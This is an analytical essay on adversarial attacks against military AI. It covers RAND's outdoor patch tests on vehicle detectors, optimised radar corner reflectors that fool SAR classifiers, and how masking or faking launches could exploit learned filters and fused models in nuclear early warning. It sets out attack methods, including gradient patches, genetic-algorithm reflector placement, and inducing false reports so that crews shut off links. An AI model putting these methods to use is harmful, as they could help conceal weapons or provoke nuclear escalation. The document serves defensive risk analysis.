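RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, tested adversarial patches outdoors. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined a near future in which American software searches optical images, SAR images and intercepted signals for a valuable enemy object, and people review what it finds. They studied only attempts to hide the object and left decoys for later work.

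The RAND team first measured how much knowledge of the classifier helps an attacker, using a simple network that sorted tiny photographs into ten categories with 73% accuracy. A one-step gradient attack by an attacker who knew everything about the network cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%, and to 20% after training on blurred pictures. The attack transferred much better here than between the deepfake detectors. The team suggests that one reason is the uniformity of the photographs, which may have made the attacker's network very similar to the target.

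The field test used three vehicle detectors trained on overhead images, and the team again knew everything about them. Adding patches to images digitally cut detection almost to zero. The team then attached printed patches to a Jeep Wrangler and drove it through foliage and high desert while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). At 100 feet, patches made the detectors treat the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the patches stopped working.

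The test had weaknesses: none of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often classified the Jeep as a building even without patches. The report also gives no overall success rate for the outdoor trials. The patches' loss of effect with height is still plausible.

The RAND team concluded that an attacker would need patches at least the size of a football field to fool distant sensors, which is too large for a moving vehicle. A rough pixel count supports this. The roof of a launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide covers about 240 pixels in an image with half-metre resolution. The smallest square in the Johns Hopkins study had 3,600 half-metre cells.

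RAND's second argument applies less well to satellites. The team calculated that even if a patch worked 99% of the time, video at 30 frames a second would give one correct detection every 3.3 seconds, enough to follow the vehicle. A satellite system that took five pictures a day would get one every 20 days. Both figures assume that errors in different pictures are independent, but a patch that fools a detector once will often fool it again a moment later.

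### Corner reflectors in radar images

According to Zhang and colleagues, a metal corner reflector only a foot wide can return as strong an echo in SAR images as an object with a radar cross-section of 500 square metres. They simulated how such reflectors would affect a detector that finds vehicles in larger scenes and identifies their type. They scored the detector from 0 to 100 on both tasks combined. The score fell from 57 to 32 when a reflector sat at the centre of each vehicle, but did not change when reflectors were placed at random in the scene. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56.

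A reflector sends back a strong echo only over about a quarter of a circle, and an attacker rarely knows from which side the next satellite will look. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker did know. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, removed that assumption by averaging over many viewing angles, much as the method behind the 3D-printed turtle does. They looked for the arrangement Θ that maximises

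(1/N) Σₙ L( f( Oₙ(scene) + Oₙ(reflectors, Θ) ), true label )

Oₙ is the radar image from the n-th angle, f is the classifier and L is its loss. To compute the reflectors' part of the image, the team modelled how radio waves bounce between the metal plates and then processed the simulated echoes as a real SAR system would. Thirteen numbers describe the positions and directions of the four reflectors, which are 30 cm on each side and all face different ways. A genetic algorithm searched for good values by repeatedly combining and altering the best arrangements.

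The target was a network that identified ten types of vehicle with 99.6% accuracy. Optimised arrangements of reflectors caused it to misclassify 69.1% of images on average, compared with 7.4% for random arrangements. The rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight. Arrangements computed on this network also fooled another one, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, but arrangements computed on other networks were generally less effective on models they had not been computed on. All the networks were trained on the same collection of vehicle images, which makes it easier for an attack to transfer between them.

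The gap between 69.1% and 7.4% probably overstates the value of optimisation. The random arrangements could place reflectors anywhere in the scene and tilt them away from the radar, whereas a soldier without a computer would put them on the vehicle. When RAND did roughly that, the detector's score fell by nearly half. The two studies used different measures, so it remains unclear how much better optimised placement is than common-sense placement.

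SAIPAS also favours the attacker by assuming that the attacker knows the radar's technical specifications and by counting any wrong label as a success. A missile launcher that the software labels "tank" would still interest an analyst, though. The ten types include tanks, a howitzer and a bulldozer, but no missile launcher. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet published a test of such an attack with real reflectors and a radar in flight.

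### Nets and dummy launchers

Armies hid launchers and built decoys long before anyone trained a neural network to find them. Iraq used dummy Scud launchers to fool human aircrews in the 1991 Gulf War, and the US Air Force's own survey afterwards could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed a single real mobile launcher. The table compares these older methods with the ones from the experiments.

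| Method | What it takes | Effect on a human analyst | Knowledge of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed panel, 50 m wide | About 250 litres of paint per coat, plus a substitute model and test images | Hides what is beneath it, but the panel may look odd | Needed |
| Computed reflectors | About a square metre of sheet metal for four, plus a substitute model and the radar's specifications | Bright spots that suggest a man-made object | Needed |
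| Camouflage net | Ordinary military equipment that moves with the launcher | Hides or blurs the launcher | Not needed |
| Dummy launcher | Anything from a plywood shape to a replica with realistic heat and radar echoes | Looks like a launcher if it is good enough | Not needed |

A camouflage net works against both classifiers and people because it removes the information they rely on. A net made only for visible light may do little against radar, so hiding from several kinds of sensor costs more. An adversarial pattern leaves the information in the image and exploits a weakness in one model, and the defender can remove that weakness by retraining.

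Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about transmitters that inject false signals into a SAR image. Someone able to do that could fool people as well as software, so they would have little reason to add a pattern that fools only the software. Their experiment with voice recordings also suggests that computed attacks can be unnecessary. A computed attack lowered a program's accuracy at recognising speakers from 82% to 70%, while slightly reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the computed attack was originally designed to fool programs that transcribe speech.

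Optimisation is most useful when software makes the decision alone. CloudScout is the clearest case, since it decides whether the satellite sends a picture, and a net over one launcher would not change that decision. An attacker might also combine the two approaches by using a computer to find the cheapest dummy that a classifier still accepts as a launcher. An analyst who opened the image would dismiss a crude dummy, but hundreds of them could take up a lot of analysts' time. RAND recognised this danger and noted that the false detections would also give the defender examples for retraining. None of the four studies tested it, though the Johns Hopkins experiment came closest by making pictures of one kind of place pass for another.

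### He's case for a serious threat

Jingjie He, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is more worried. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025) argues that AI makes satellite analysis for arms control more efficient but also exposes it to attacks on the models, with consequences for nuclear security. It lists four threats: corrupting the training data, fooling a finished model, working out what data a model learned from, and copying the model. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) brought the subject to readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

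Only the second threat is an adversarial example, but copying a model would make adversarial examples easier to compute. The size of this advantage is disputed. In RAND's test with small photographs, keeping the network secret did very little to protect it. But attacks made for one deepfake detector rarely worked on another, so a stolen copy of the targeted detector would help an attacker a great deal.

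All four studies confirm that the models are vulnerable, at least when the attacker can edit the image or simulate the scene. RAND disputes only whether this vulnerability is a serious military risk. Its case is strong for a mobile launcher hidden under a printed patch, because the patch has to be large, the launcher has to move, and an analyst who discovers the trick can have the software updated within hours. The 2026 article cites the Johns Hopkins study, whose results are purely digital, but not RAND's report.

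RAND's reassurance, however, applies to fewer cases than its conclusion suggests. A fixed base can keep a large panel in place for years. RAND's advice about reflectors depends on retraining, which requires someone to notice the attack, and RAND admits that an attack meant to hide something is hard to notice. RAND also assumes that the image reaches the ground. The concern raised by He is therefore better founded for fixed sites, and for satellites that discard images on board, than for moving launchers.

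## Why false alarms and missed launches are not equally easy to cause

Fooling a classifier changes one label, but causing a false alarm or a missed launch takes further steps, which are harder for one error than for the other. In a system like the American one, where a filter removes tracks and a second type of sensor is supposed to confirm the first, a learned classifier gives more help to an attacker trying to hide a launch than to one trying to cause a false alarm. The reverse can be true if the classifier does a different job or the system combines its sensor data under a different rule. Nobody has published real success rates for attacks on a warning system, so the worked examples use invented ones.

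### A filter can only take tracks away

A track filter can only remove tracks from the list the sensor software produces, so it cannot create an alarm. An attacker who forges a track must also get it past the filter. If the filter fails to remove the forgery, the operator sees what they would have seen without a filter. But the filter can also discard the track of a real launch, which gives the system a new way to miss one.

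Unlike a filter, a learned detector searches the sensor data and flags possible launches itself. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes possible uses of this kind. A model might combine data from many satellites to predict a missile's path before any radar has picked it up, or compare a new infrared signature with those of earlier launches from the same place. The Space Force's project is a filter. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) presents it as a way to help operators rule out false alarms.

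The effect of adding a new detector depends on whether the older software keeps running. If either program can put a track on the screen, the new one adds false alarms but no missed launches, because an attack that hides a launch must also fool the old one.

| Job of the learned model | New risk of a false alarm | New risk of a missed launch |
|---|---|---|
| Labels tracks, leaves all of them on screen | Only if the operator trusts the label too much | Only if the operator trusts the label too much |
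| Removes tracks | None directly | Yes |
| Proposes launches alongside older software | Yes | None directly |
| Proposes launches in place of older software | Yes | Yes |

The entry "none directly" for a filter needs a qualification, because removing false tracks makes the remaining ones more credible. A filter that cuts false tracks by 80% and keeps every real one, as the Space Force's did in its proof-of-concept study, raises the odds that any remaining track is real by a factor of five. A crew would be right to take the remaining tracks more seriously, but it would then also be more likely to trust a forged track that got through the filter.

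Let s be the chance that a forged track survives the filter, a₀ the chance that an operator accepts it when there is no filter, and a₁ the chance that an operator accepts it after it has passed one. The attack succeeds with probability a₀ without the filter and s × a₁ with it, so the filter helps the attacker if

a₁ / a₀ > 1 / s

For example, suppose half of all forgeries pass the filter, and operators would have accepted 10% of forgeries without it. The filter then makes it easier to trigger a false alarm if operators accept more than 20% of the forgeries that pass.

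According to Hruby and Miller, people tend at first to distrust a machine's advice when it contradicts their experience, but some research suggests that over time they come to accept it even against their own expert judgement. Psychologists call this acceptance automation bias. It would also make masking attacks more effective, since an operator who has seen the filter be right thousands of times has little reason to reopen a track that it labels false.

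### Both sensors, or either one

Suppose an attacker can fool each of two sensors with probability 0.1, and that success against one has no bearing on success against the other. If the system reports a launch only when both sensors detect it, a triggering attack has to fool both:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

A masking attack has to fool at least one:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

The attacker therefore has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm and a 19% chance of causing a missed launch. If a report from either sensor is enough, the chances are 19% for a false alarm and 1% for a missed launch. With a third independent sensor, and a rule that any two of the three are enough for a report, the chance of each error would be 2.8%.

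| Rule for reporting a launch | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed launch |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two sensors | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two sensors | 19% | 1% |
| Any two of three sensors | 2.8% | 2.8% |

These figures assume that the attacker tries to fool every sensor and that each is equally easy to fool, but a real attacker can choose which sensors to target. If both sensors must agree before an alarm is raised, an attacker who wants to mask a launch can target only the weaker sensor, while one who wants a false alarm must fool both. The weaker sensor may also differ between the two attacks. For example, it is easy to create a bright point that an infrared satellite will detect, but very hard to hide a plume from it.

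Real warning systems don't follow any one of these rules throughout. The American system normally checks a satellite detection against ground radar before warning national leaders, but Hruby and Miller discuss a faster option. If a launch seems to come from a site where satellites have already observed preparations, NORAD could send the warning before a second sensor confirms it and correct it later. Leaders would get the most time to decide, but for the first few minutes the warning would depend on a single sensor. A classifier that wrongly found launchers in satellite images could then make it easier for a forged infrared track to trigger a warning.

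Regional warning leans the same way all the time.

Hruby and Miller report that Russia's system, by contrast, automatically warns the leadership as soon as it records a launch, while a duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is a mistake. A triggering attack there would not have to convince the officer before the first warning went out. They wrote in 2021 that China relied entirely on ground-based sensors, although Russia was helping it build a system that probably included satellites. A country with only one type of sensor gets neither the low false-alarm rate of the first rule nor the low miss rate of the second.

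#### What happens when one model reads both sensors

Several proposals would have a learned model combine the infrared and radar data. *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (Tamburrini, 2023) reports that a US government commission on AI recommended such fusion in 2021 to check single-sensor detections and potentially eliminate false ones. Hruby and Miller mention a reported project called Pathfinder that fuses military, commercial and government sensor data for NORAD. The engine the Defense Innovation Unit has requested is another example.

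Fusion could well reduce accidental errors, but it gives a deliberate attacker one model to fool instead of two separate assessments. If the chance of fooling the fused model is also 0.1, false alarms and missed launches each have a probability of 0.1. The false-alarm probability is then ten times that of two independent sensors that must agree, and the missed-launch probability is about half.

The fused model might be harder to fool than a model that uses either sensor alone, because an attacker would have to keep the infrared and radar data consistent with each other. But it might have learned to rely almost entirely on the infrared data, because in training the infrared track always came first and was nearly always right. The attacker would then need to alter only the infrared data. A designer can guard against this by keeping a separate radar assessment that the fused model cannot override.

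### Fifty missiles and one model

An attacker planning a large strike has to mask many missiles. If the attacker masks each one independently with probability 0.9, the chance of masking all n of them is 0.9ⁿ:

| Missiles in the attack | Chance that all of them go unreported |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

On these assumptions, a large surprise attack is almost impossible to hide. The attacker would need a 98.6% chance of masking each missile to have a 50% chance of masking all 50.

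This result depends mostly on the assumption of independence, which is doubtful. One filter would judge all 50 tracks, using the same features and threshold. The missiles would probably be of one or two types, launched within minutes of each other and in view of the same satellites. If the filter misjudges the first missile because of a property they all share, it will probably misjudge the rest. In the extreme case, where a single weakness decides every track, the chance of masking all 50 stays at 90%.

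Reality presumably lies somewhere between. Let c be the probability that one shared weakness settles every case, with the cases otherwise independent:

P(all masked) = c × 0.9 + (1 − c) × 0.9⁵⁰

When c is 0.1, the attacker's chance of success is about 9.5%, roughly 18 times higher than with full independence. When c is 0.5, it is about 45%. A small chance of a common failure therefore matters more than almost any improvement in average accuracy on single tracks.

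The tests on commercial cars give some experimental support for correlated failure. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations three times each, and two succeeded in every run while the other 28 failed in every run. If the runs had been independent, each with the overall success rate, only about one combination in 3,400 would have succeeded all three times. Failures are not always so strongly correlated, since the 3D-printed turtle fooled its network in most photographs but not all. Neither experiment involved anything like a missile track, but both suggest that 50 attempts against one model are more like a single attempt than 50 independent ones.

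More satellites would not necessarily protect against adversarial examples. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect large constellations in low orbit to make attack warning more resilient than a few satellites in geosynchronous orbit. That is a good argument for large constellations if the enemy shoots at satellites. But if every satellite feeds the same classifier, the extra views remove errors caused by one satellite's angle or noise and do not fix the model's own weakness.

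#### How many tracks make an attack believable?

An attacker may not need to mask every missile, because an operator might dismiss a few detections as a false alarm. Tamburrini recounts that Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false alarm in 1983, later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. If an attacker masks each of 50 missiles with probability 0.9, the operator sees five on average.

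Suppose that assessors treat a warning as an attack only when they see at least k tracks. A masking attack then succeeds if fewer than k of the 50 missiles show up as tracks. If a triggering attack uses 50 forged tracks, each with a 0.1 probability of passing the classifier, it succeeds when at least k of them pass.

| Tracks needed before the crew believes in an attack | Masking 50 real missiles succeeds | Forging 50 missiles succeeds |
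|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 2.5% |

The two columns add up to 100% because one track in ten gets through in both cases. With other probabilities they wouldn't, but there would still be a trade-off, because a crew that waits for more tracks is harder to fool with forged ones but easier to surprise. Real crews don't count tracks this mechanically, and they would treat a handful of missiles heading for Washington differently from a handful over the Pacific.

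Fifty forged tracks are also far harder to arrange than the table implies. Heat alone does not produce a convincing infrared track, so each forgery might need its own rocket. An attacker who could afford only five forgeries and needed all of them to pass would succeed once in 100,000 attempts if their outcomes were independent, or once in ten if a single weakness made all five pass or fail together.

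When the same weakness determines how every track is classified, the number of tracks the crew waits for makes no difference. Masking succeeds 90% of the time and forgery 10%, whether the crew requires one track or ten. Waiting for a larger attack protects against errors that occur independently, but it offers little protection against an opponent who has found a fault that all the tracks share.

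### How long the deception has to last

A masking attack starts with a real missile, which produces a plume, a trajectory and eventually a radar echo. The attacker has to remove some of this evidence or make it look like something harmless. In a triggering attack, there is no missile, so the attacker has to create the evidence. This makes a decoy harder to construct, but hiding a missile requires keeping up the deception for longer.

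An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and Hruby and Miller estimate that leaders have about 15 minutes of that to decide on a response. If the attacker masks the launch from the infrared satellites only, a ground radar may still detect the missile partway through its flight, so the defender gets a late warning. Suppose the radar detects the missile 15 minutes before impact, and assessing the attack and sending orders takes ten minutes. Leaders then have five minutes to decide instead of 15, and no infrared data to corroborate the radar.

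A late warning could be nearly as useful to an attacker as no warning, and it could also lead the defender to make a mistake. Leaders with five minutes and one sensor are more likely to misjudge what they see than leaders with 15 minutes and two sensors.

A false alarm can take effect faster than a missed launch. It only has to last until somebody acts on it, and putting bombers on alert takes less evidence than launching missiles. But a false alarm is also easier to disprove with time. A forged infrared track implies where a radar should find a missile, and if the radar finds nothing there, the alarm loses most of its credibility within minutes. The danger is that the defender will do something irreversible before then.

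The design of the filter affects how long a masking attack must work. If the filter classifies each track once and deletes those it rejects, the attacker has to fool it only once, but if it reclassifies the track every ten seconds during a three-minute burn, the attacker has to fool it 18 times. If each attempt had a 90% chance of success and the results were independent, the track would stay hidden throughout only 15% of the time. Successive classifications of one track are strongly correlated, so the true figure would be higher. Repeated classification still favours the defender, because the missile's motion becomes more distinctive as it accelerates.

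Judging each track repeatedly also makes forgery harder if the filter can withdraw a track it has already passed, such as one from a ground fire that never climbs.

### Who gains from each error

The clearest reason to mask a launch is to strike before the other side can respond. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describe an attacker who believes it can stop an AI from recognising a first strike, perhaps because it thinks it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI would classify as safe while the missiles were in flight.

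A nuclear planner would need to be extremely sure that a launch would go undetected. A 90% chance of surprise leaves a 10% chance of an alert opponent with all its forces intact, and the planner could not test the weakness beforehand. Even perfect concealment would leave the opponent's missile submarines at sea, which do not need warning to survive. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a 2025 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, expect key parts of the most advanced states' retaliatory forces to remain survivable in the near term. Smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may be more exposed.

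An attacker needs much less certainty in a conventional regional attack. If a state fires a volley of short-range missiles at an airbase, each one that the warning system misses or reports late gives the people there less time to take shelter. If the masking fails, the attacker loses little, since the defenders only get the warning they would have had anyway. The motive for masking is therefore most plausible in regional war, where warning is also weakest.

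Motives for a false alarm are less obvious. A state that convinces its opponent that a nuclear attack is coming risks becoming the target of the retaliation. Hruby and Miller suggest that a third party might feed a warning system false signals of an incoming missile as a diversion. They present both this and hiding a launch as possible cyberattacks that subvert a data stream. Causing a false alarm physically would be much harder, because the false track would have to begin in the territory or patrol area of the country to be blamed, where a third party could hardly set up a rocket unnoticed.

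An adversary might have more modest reasons to cause false alarms, such as seeing how a crew reacts, tiring it out during a crisis, or making its commanders distrust the system. That distrust could make a later masking attack easier. If a run of false alarms led a crew to wait for five tracks instead of one, the chance of masking 50 missiles in the independent example would rise from 0.5% to 43%. But the adversary would have to reveal its method several times to achieve this.

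A state's confidence that it can fool a classifier can matter even if it never tries. Geist and Lohn argue that the effect of AI on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can do. A state that wrongly believes it can blind its opponent's classifier might start a war as a result. But a state that is confident it can hide its mobile launchers from an opponent's image classifiers has less reason to fear a disarming strike, and less reason to fire early.

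### Which error analysts fear more

Geist and Lohn draw on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants from nuclear policy, AI research and related fields. They sort the participants' opinions into three camps. "Complacents" doubted that AI would become good enough to upset the nuclear balance. "Alarmists" thought that even a barely working AI could frighten an opponent, or fail if someone relied on it. "Subversionists" focused on an adversary's ability to trick the AI, and the fear of a masked first strike comes from this group.

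The example of a launch pattern that looks safe involves an AI that advises leaders on escalation, which is a broader system than a track filter. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that changing the inputs may be harder in nuclear matters than in image recognition, because an adversary may not know exactly what the inputs are. They correctly add that such attacks do not require access to the trained model, but in later experiments the rate at which attacks transferred to unseen models has ranged from very low to very high.

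According to the study, more reliable AI could also reduce false alarms like the one in 1983, and therefore the risk that a state planning to launch under attack will respond to an attack that isn't happening.

Tamburrini puts more weight on the false alarm. A classifier that wrongly detected intercontinental missiles might trigger an unjustified nuclear response, and even a very rare mistake in missile warning could be catastrophic. He mentions the missed launch too, but most of his argument concerns errors that a person would never make. His examples are the turtle that a network classified as a rifle and a stop sign that a classifier labeled a 30 mph speed limit after researchers changed its lighting with a cheap projector. He argues from these that nobody can exclude similar errors in early warning.

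That conclusion is hard to dispute but fairly weak. The experiments show that learned image classifiers have such faults, but not how often a classifier of infrared tracks would have them or whether an attacker could trigger them through a satellite's sensor.

His point about time is stronger. Supporters of AI in missile warning hope it will process data faster and give leaders more time to think. But if people must check every classification because the model might be wrong in strange ways, the checking could use up the time saved. This holds even if no one attacks the model.

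Chernavskikh and Palayer write mainly about AI outside nuclear systems, including software that advises commanders. They warn that misidentified threats could lead to unintended escalation and that attacks on a model's integrity could cause critical errors in threat assessment. They do not rank false alarms against missed launches, although most of their examples concern overreaction. They suggest training standards that would require operators to cross-check several sources and challenge the AI's output. Cross-checking reduces overreaction, but if operators must wait until the sources agree, it also makes launches easier to mask, as in the two-sensor example.

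Their comparison of nuclear postures explains much of the disagreement. Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack. A false alarm could quickly lead them to an irreversible decision, while after a missed launch they could still retaliate with submarines. China and India have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and, according to SIPRI, typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. They would have more time to discover that an alarm was false, but they could lose more from an undetected attack if it destroyed a large part of a smaller force. Hruby and Miller cite studies that find this worry in China, where it has encouraged work on better warning.

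Which error is more dangerous therefore depends on the country and the kind of warning. STRATCOM calls an unreported regional missile a "mission failure," which makes sense for crews protecting soldiers under fire. The same preference for false alarms over missed launches would be reckless in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

A third group worries more about whether anyone can tell how reliable the system is than about either error. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that good methods for testing such models did not yet exist. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, warns that governments may no longer be able to assume that they can adequately test the technology in and around their nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), from CNA, an American research organisation that works largely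 on defence, lists adversary action against AI among the technical challenges. It treats leaders' difficulty in judging how AI affects the military balance as a separate risk. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that AI can improve strategic warning while adding uncertainty that destabilises deterrence.

Most of these claims rest on reasoning about warning systems rather than tests of them:

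| Claim | Made by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to an image can make a learned classifier give the wrong label | Tamburrini; Geist and Lohn | Experiments |
| A warning classifier could make the same kind of mistake | Tamburrini | Analogy with those experiments |
| An attacker might believe that it can hide a first strike from an AI | Geist and Lohn | Expert workshops, and analogy with image experiments |
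| A third party might fake an attack as a diversion | Hruby and Miller | A scenario involving a cyberattack |
| Operators may come to trust a machine too much | Hruby and Miller; SIPRI | Research and experience with other automated systems |
| Misidentified threats could cause escalation | SIPRI | Known faults of AI systems and past nuclear crises |

War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that properly implemented AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, and Agahi sees similar benefits if the systems prove reliable and support human judgement. The Space Force's proof-of-concept study provides some evidence for that view, but its tracks came from ordinary operations, with no opponent trying to defeat the filter.

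*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also raises the possibility that the risks of AI will make decision-makers more careful about where they use it, including in early warning. It calls the evidence for choosing between the optimistic and pessimistic predictions "nascent" at best. More careful decision-makers would probably favour a filter that labels tracks over one that deletes them. Labelling would remove much of the added risk of a missed launch, but also most of the saving in operators' time.

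## Whether a second sensor and a human operator catch the deception

A radar has to confirm what the infrared satellite detected, and people review the data from both. These checks make it very hard to fake a strategic attack on the United States, even if a classifier is fooled. They are weaker in the minutes before a radar can detect the missile, and weaker still in regional warning, where crews may not wait for a radar at all. They also do much less to expose a launch that an attacker has masked.

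### Forging one object for two sensors

By the time the missile's engines stop and the infrared track ends, the software can calculate the rest of its flight. A radar should therefore find an object at the predicted place and time, moving along the predicted path, and a forger has to match all three.

Suppose a missile is travelling at 7 km a second when its engines stop, and the infrared estimate of its speed is accurate to within 1%. Three minutes later, the predicted position could be wrong by about 13 km along the path. A one-degree error in the estimated heading would also put the prediction about 35 km to the side once the missile is 2,000 km from the launch site. The real accuracy is secret, and a less accurate sensor would allow a forger larger errors. But a false radar object ten seconds behind the prediction would be 70 km out of place, and it would have to keep moving correctly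 for minutes afterwards.

No cheap device produces matching false signals in both an infrared sensor and a radar. An attacker who combined a ground fire with a repeater would produce a stationary hot spot and a moving radar echo whose path doesn't lead back to it. A convincing infrared track requires a rocket anyway, so the surest way to make the signals match is to fly the repeater on that rocket, but both sensors would then correctly detect a real missile launch.

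Agreement between infrared and radar is strong evidence of a launch, but weaker evidence of what was launched. A research rocket produces real heat and a real radar echo, and so does a single missile carrying a repeater that makes it look like several on radar. One plume followed by several radar objects is not suspicious in itself, because many long-range missiles carry more than one warhead.

### Four false alarms

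The best-known false alarms in nuclear warning all came to light within minutes.

| Alarm | What misled the system | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| United States, November 1979 | Data from a simulated Soviet attack entered NORAD's live computers | The satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| United States, June 1980 | A faulty chip in communications equipment put false missile counts into messages | The counts changed without any pattern, and the sensors had detected nothing |
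| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like rocket plumes to a satellite | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted so small an attack, and radars later found nothing |
| Russia, January 1995 | On radar, a Norwegian research rocket resembled a missile fired from a submarine | Its path led away from Russia |

In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked correctly, and the errors arose in the computers and communications downstream. Officers exposed the errors by checking with the sensor sites, which was possible because those sites still had their own data.

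The 1983 alarm comes closest to an attack that makes an infrared sensor report a nonexistent launch. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes Petrov's recollection that the satellites reported rockets "with the highest degree of certainty". Petrov called it a false alarm without waiting for the radars. In 1995 the rocket was real, so an infrared satellite could only have confirmed the launch. The rocket's path showed that it was not an attack.

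None of these four cases was an adversarial example, because nobody designed the misleading input to deceive. They support using a second source of data against accidents, but they don't show how well it would work against an opponent who had planned for it, for example by faking the matching radar echo that clouds don't produce. All four were also false alarms. No country has yet suffered a nuclear missile attack, so there are no comparable cases of missed launches from which to judge masking.

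Sankaran proposes training an algorithm on past false alerts so that, in a crisis, it could give leaders the best case that an alarm is false. That might have helped during the 1983 false alarm, but the algorithm would also be one more model that an attacker could try to fool to mask a real attack.

### Minutes without radar

A radar cannot detect a missile below the radar's horizon, so until the missile rises above it, the warning depends on infrared alone. A missile on the most fuel-efficient path to a target 10,000 km away flies for about 32 minutes. A radar halfway along the route could first detect it about six minutes after launch, and a radar beside the target about 21 minutes after launch, or 11 minutes before impact. This calculation treats the engines' burn as instantaneous, so the real times would be slightly later.

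Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) write in *Prove It Before You Use It* that American planners allow at least five minutes for the launch sequence of a counterstrike. If the radar beside the target were the only sensor that could confirm the attack, leaders would have about six minutes between confirmation and the last moment to fire. Falcone and colleagues would rather let the president give a delayed order and cancel it if the warning proved false. The delay would allow time for a second sensor, or the impact itself, to show whether the attack was real. They concede that the plan could fail if an adversary produced a convincing false signal across several systems and then cut communications. Some flights are also much shorter than 32 minutes, and Sankaran puts the shortest at eight.

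Radar coverage has gaps as well. According to Hayes, STRATCOM's 2011 instruction rates infrared and radar systems separately, each as "green" if it covers at least 75% of a defined threat area. If each covered exactly 75%, both would be green even though the area covered by both could be as little as half of the total. Actual coverage may be far better, but a green rating does not mean that a radar could confirm every launch the satellites detect.

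In regional warning, crews send the warning first and verify it afterwards. The crew that detects a launch opens a conference call and reports the nearest country to the launch and, where local procedures require it, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center receives this report at the same time as the forces in the region. Its staff then work out whether the data are real or false, and meanwhile tell the forces the worst case. A forged infrared track could therefore send soldiers to shelter if it went undetected until that first call. Viewing a plume from two satellites helps to locate it, but both satellites detect infrared, so the second is not a fully independent check.

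The instruction also creates a less obvious way to mount a masking attack. When a system fault keeps producing false reports, it requires the crew to switch off its outgoing links, if necessary, until somebody fixes the problem. An adversary who could cause enough false reports might therefore get a crew to stop its own warnings. Other crews receive data from the same satellites and could still report, so this would probably disrupt one channel rather than cut off warning for a whole region.

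Requiring more agreement between sensors also makes a system miss more real events. In *Bolt Out of the Blue*, published in War on the Rocks, Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley describe this problem in the satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions. If the ground software waits for several sensors to agree, it reports fewer real explosions, which insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome". The two-sensor example in the previous section showed the same trade-off for infrared and radar.

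### One model that reads both sensors

Dual phenomenology requires a separate conclusion from each sensor, which engineers call decision-level fusion. A learned model can instead combine the sensors' data earlier and produce a single answer, and the difference matters when one sensor's data are false.

Suppose software scores the data from each of two sensors, giving a positive score if the data point to a launch and a negative score if they point away from one. A separate rule raises the alarm only if both scores are above 2. A fused rule raises the alarm if the sum of the scores is above 4.

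| Case | Infrared | Radar | Separate rule | Fused rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged infrared track, nothing on radar | 9 | −3 | No alarm | Alarm |
| Real launch, infrared track partly masked | −1 | 7 | No alarm | Alarm |
| Real launch, infrared track strongly masked | −5 | 7 | No alarm | No alarm |

A strong enough infrared forgery can trigger a warning under the fused rule even when the radar detects nothing, which cannot happen under the separate rule. But the fused rule can also detect a partly masked launch that the separate rule would miss, so fusion can help against attacks that hide a launch while weakening the defence against attacks that fake one. A trained model could in principle learn to require both sensors to agree, but it might instead learn to rely on the infrared data alone.

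Most of the experiments on fused models concern self-driving cars, which combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, altered only what the camera recorded. They used the gradients of six fused models to design printed patches that would make objects disappear, as in a masking attack. A patch attached to an object cut the models' average detection score for it from 0.728 to 0.156. Patches on the road or another part of the background worked on only two of the models, where they lowered overall detection performance from 0.824 to 0.353.

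The camera is normally the less important sensor in these models, since lidar alone gives better results than a camera alone. An attacker may not need to fool the sensor that contributes most. However, the attacks focused on models that combine the data early, so they are evidence against replacing dual phenomenology with a fused model, not against dual phenomenology itself.

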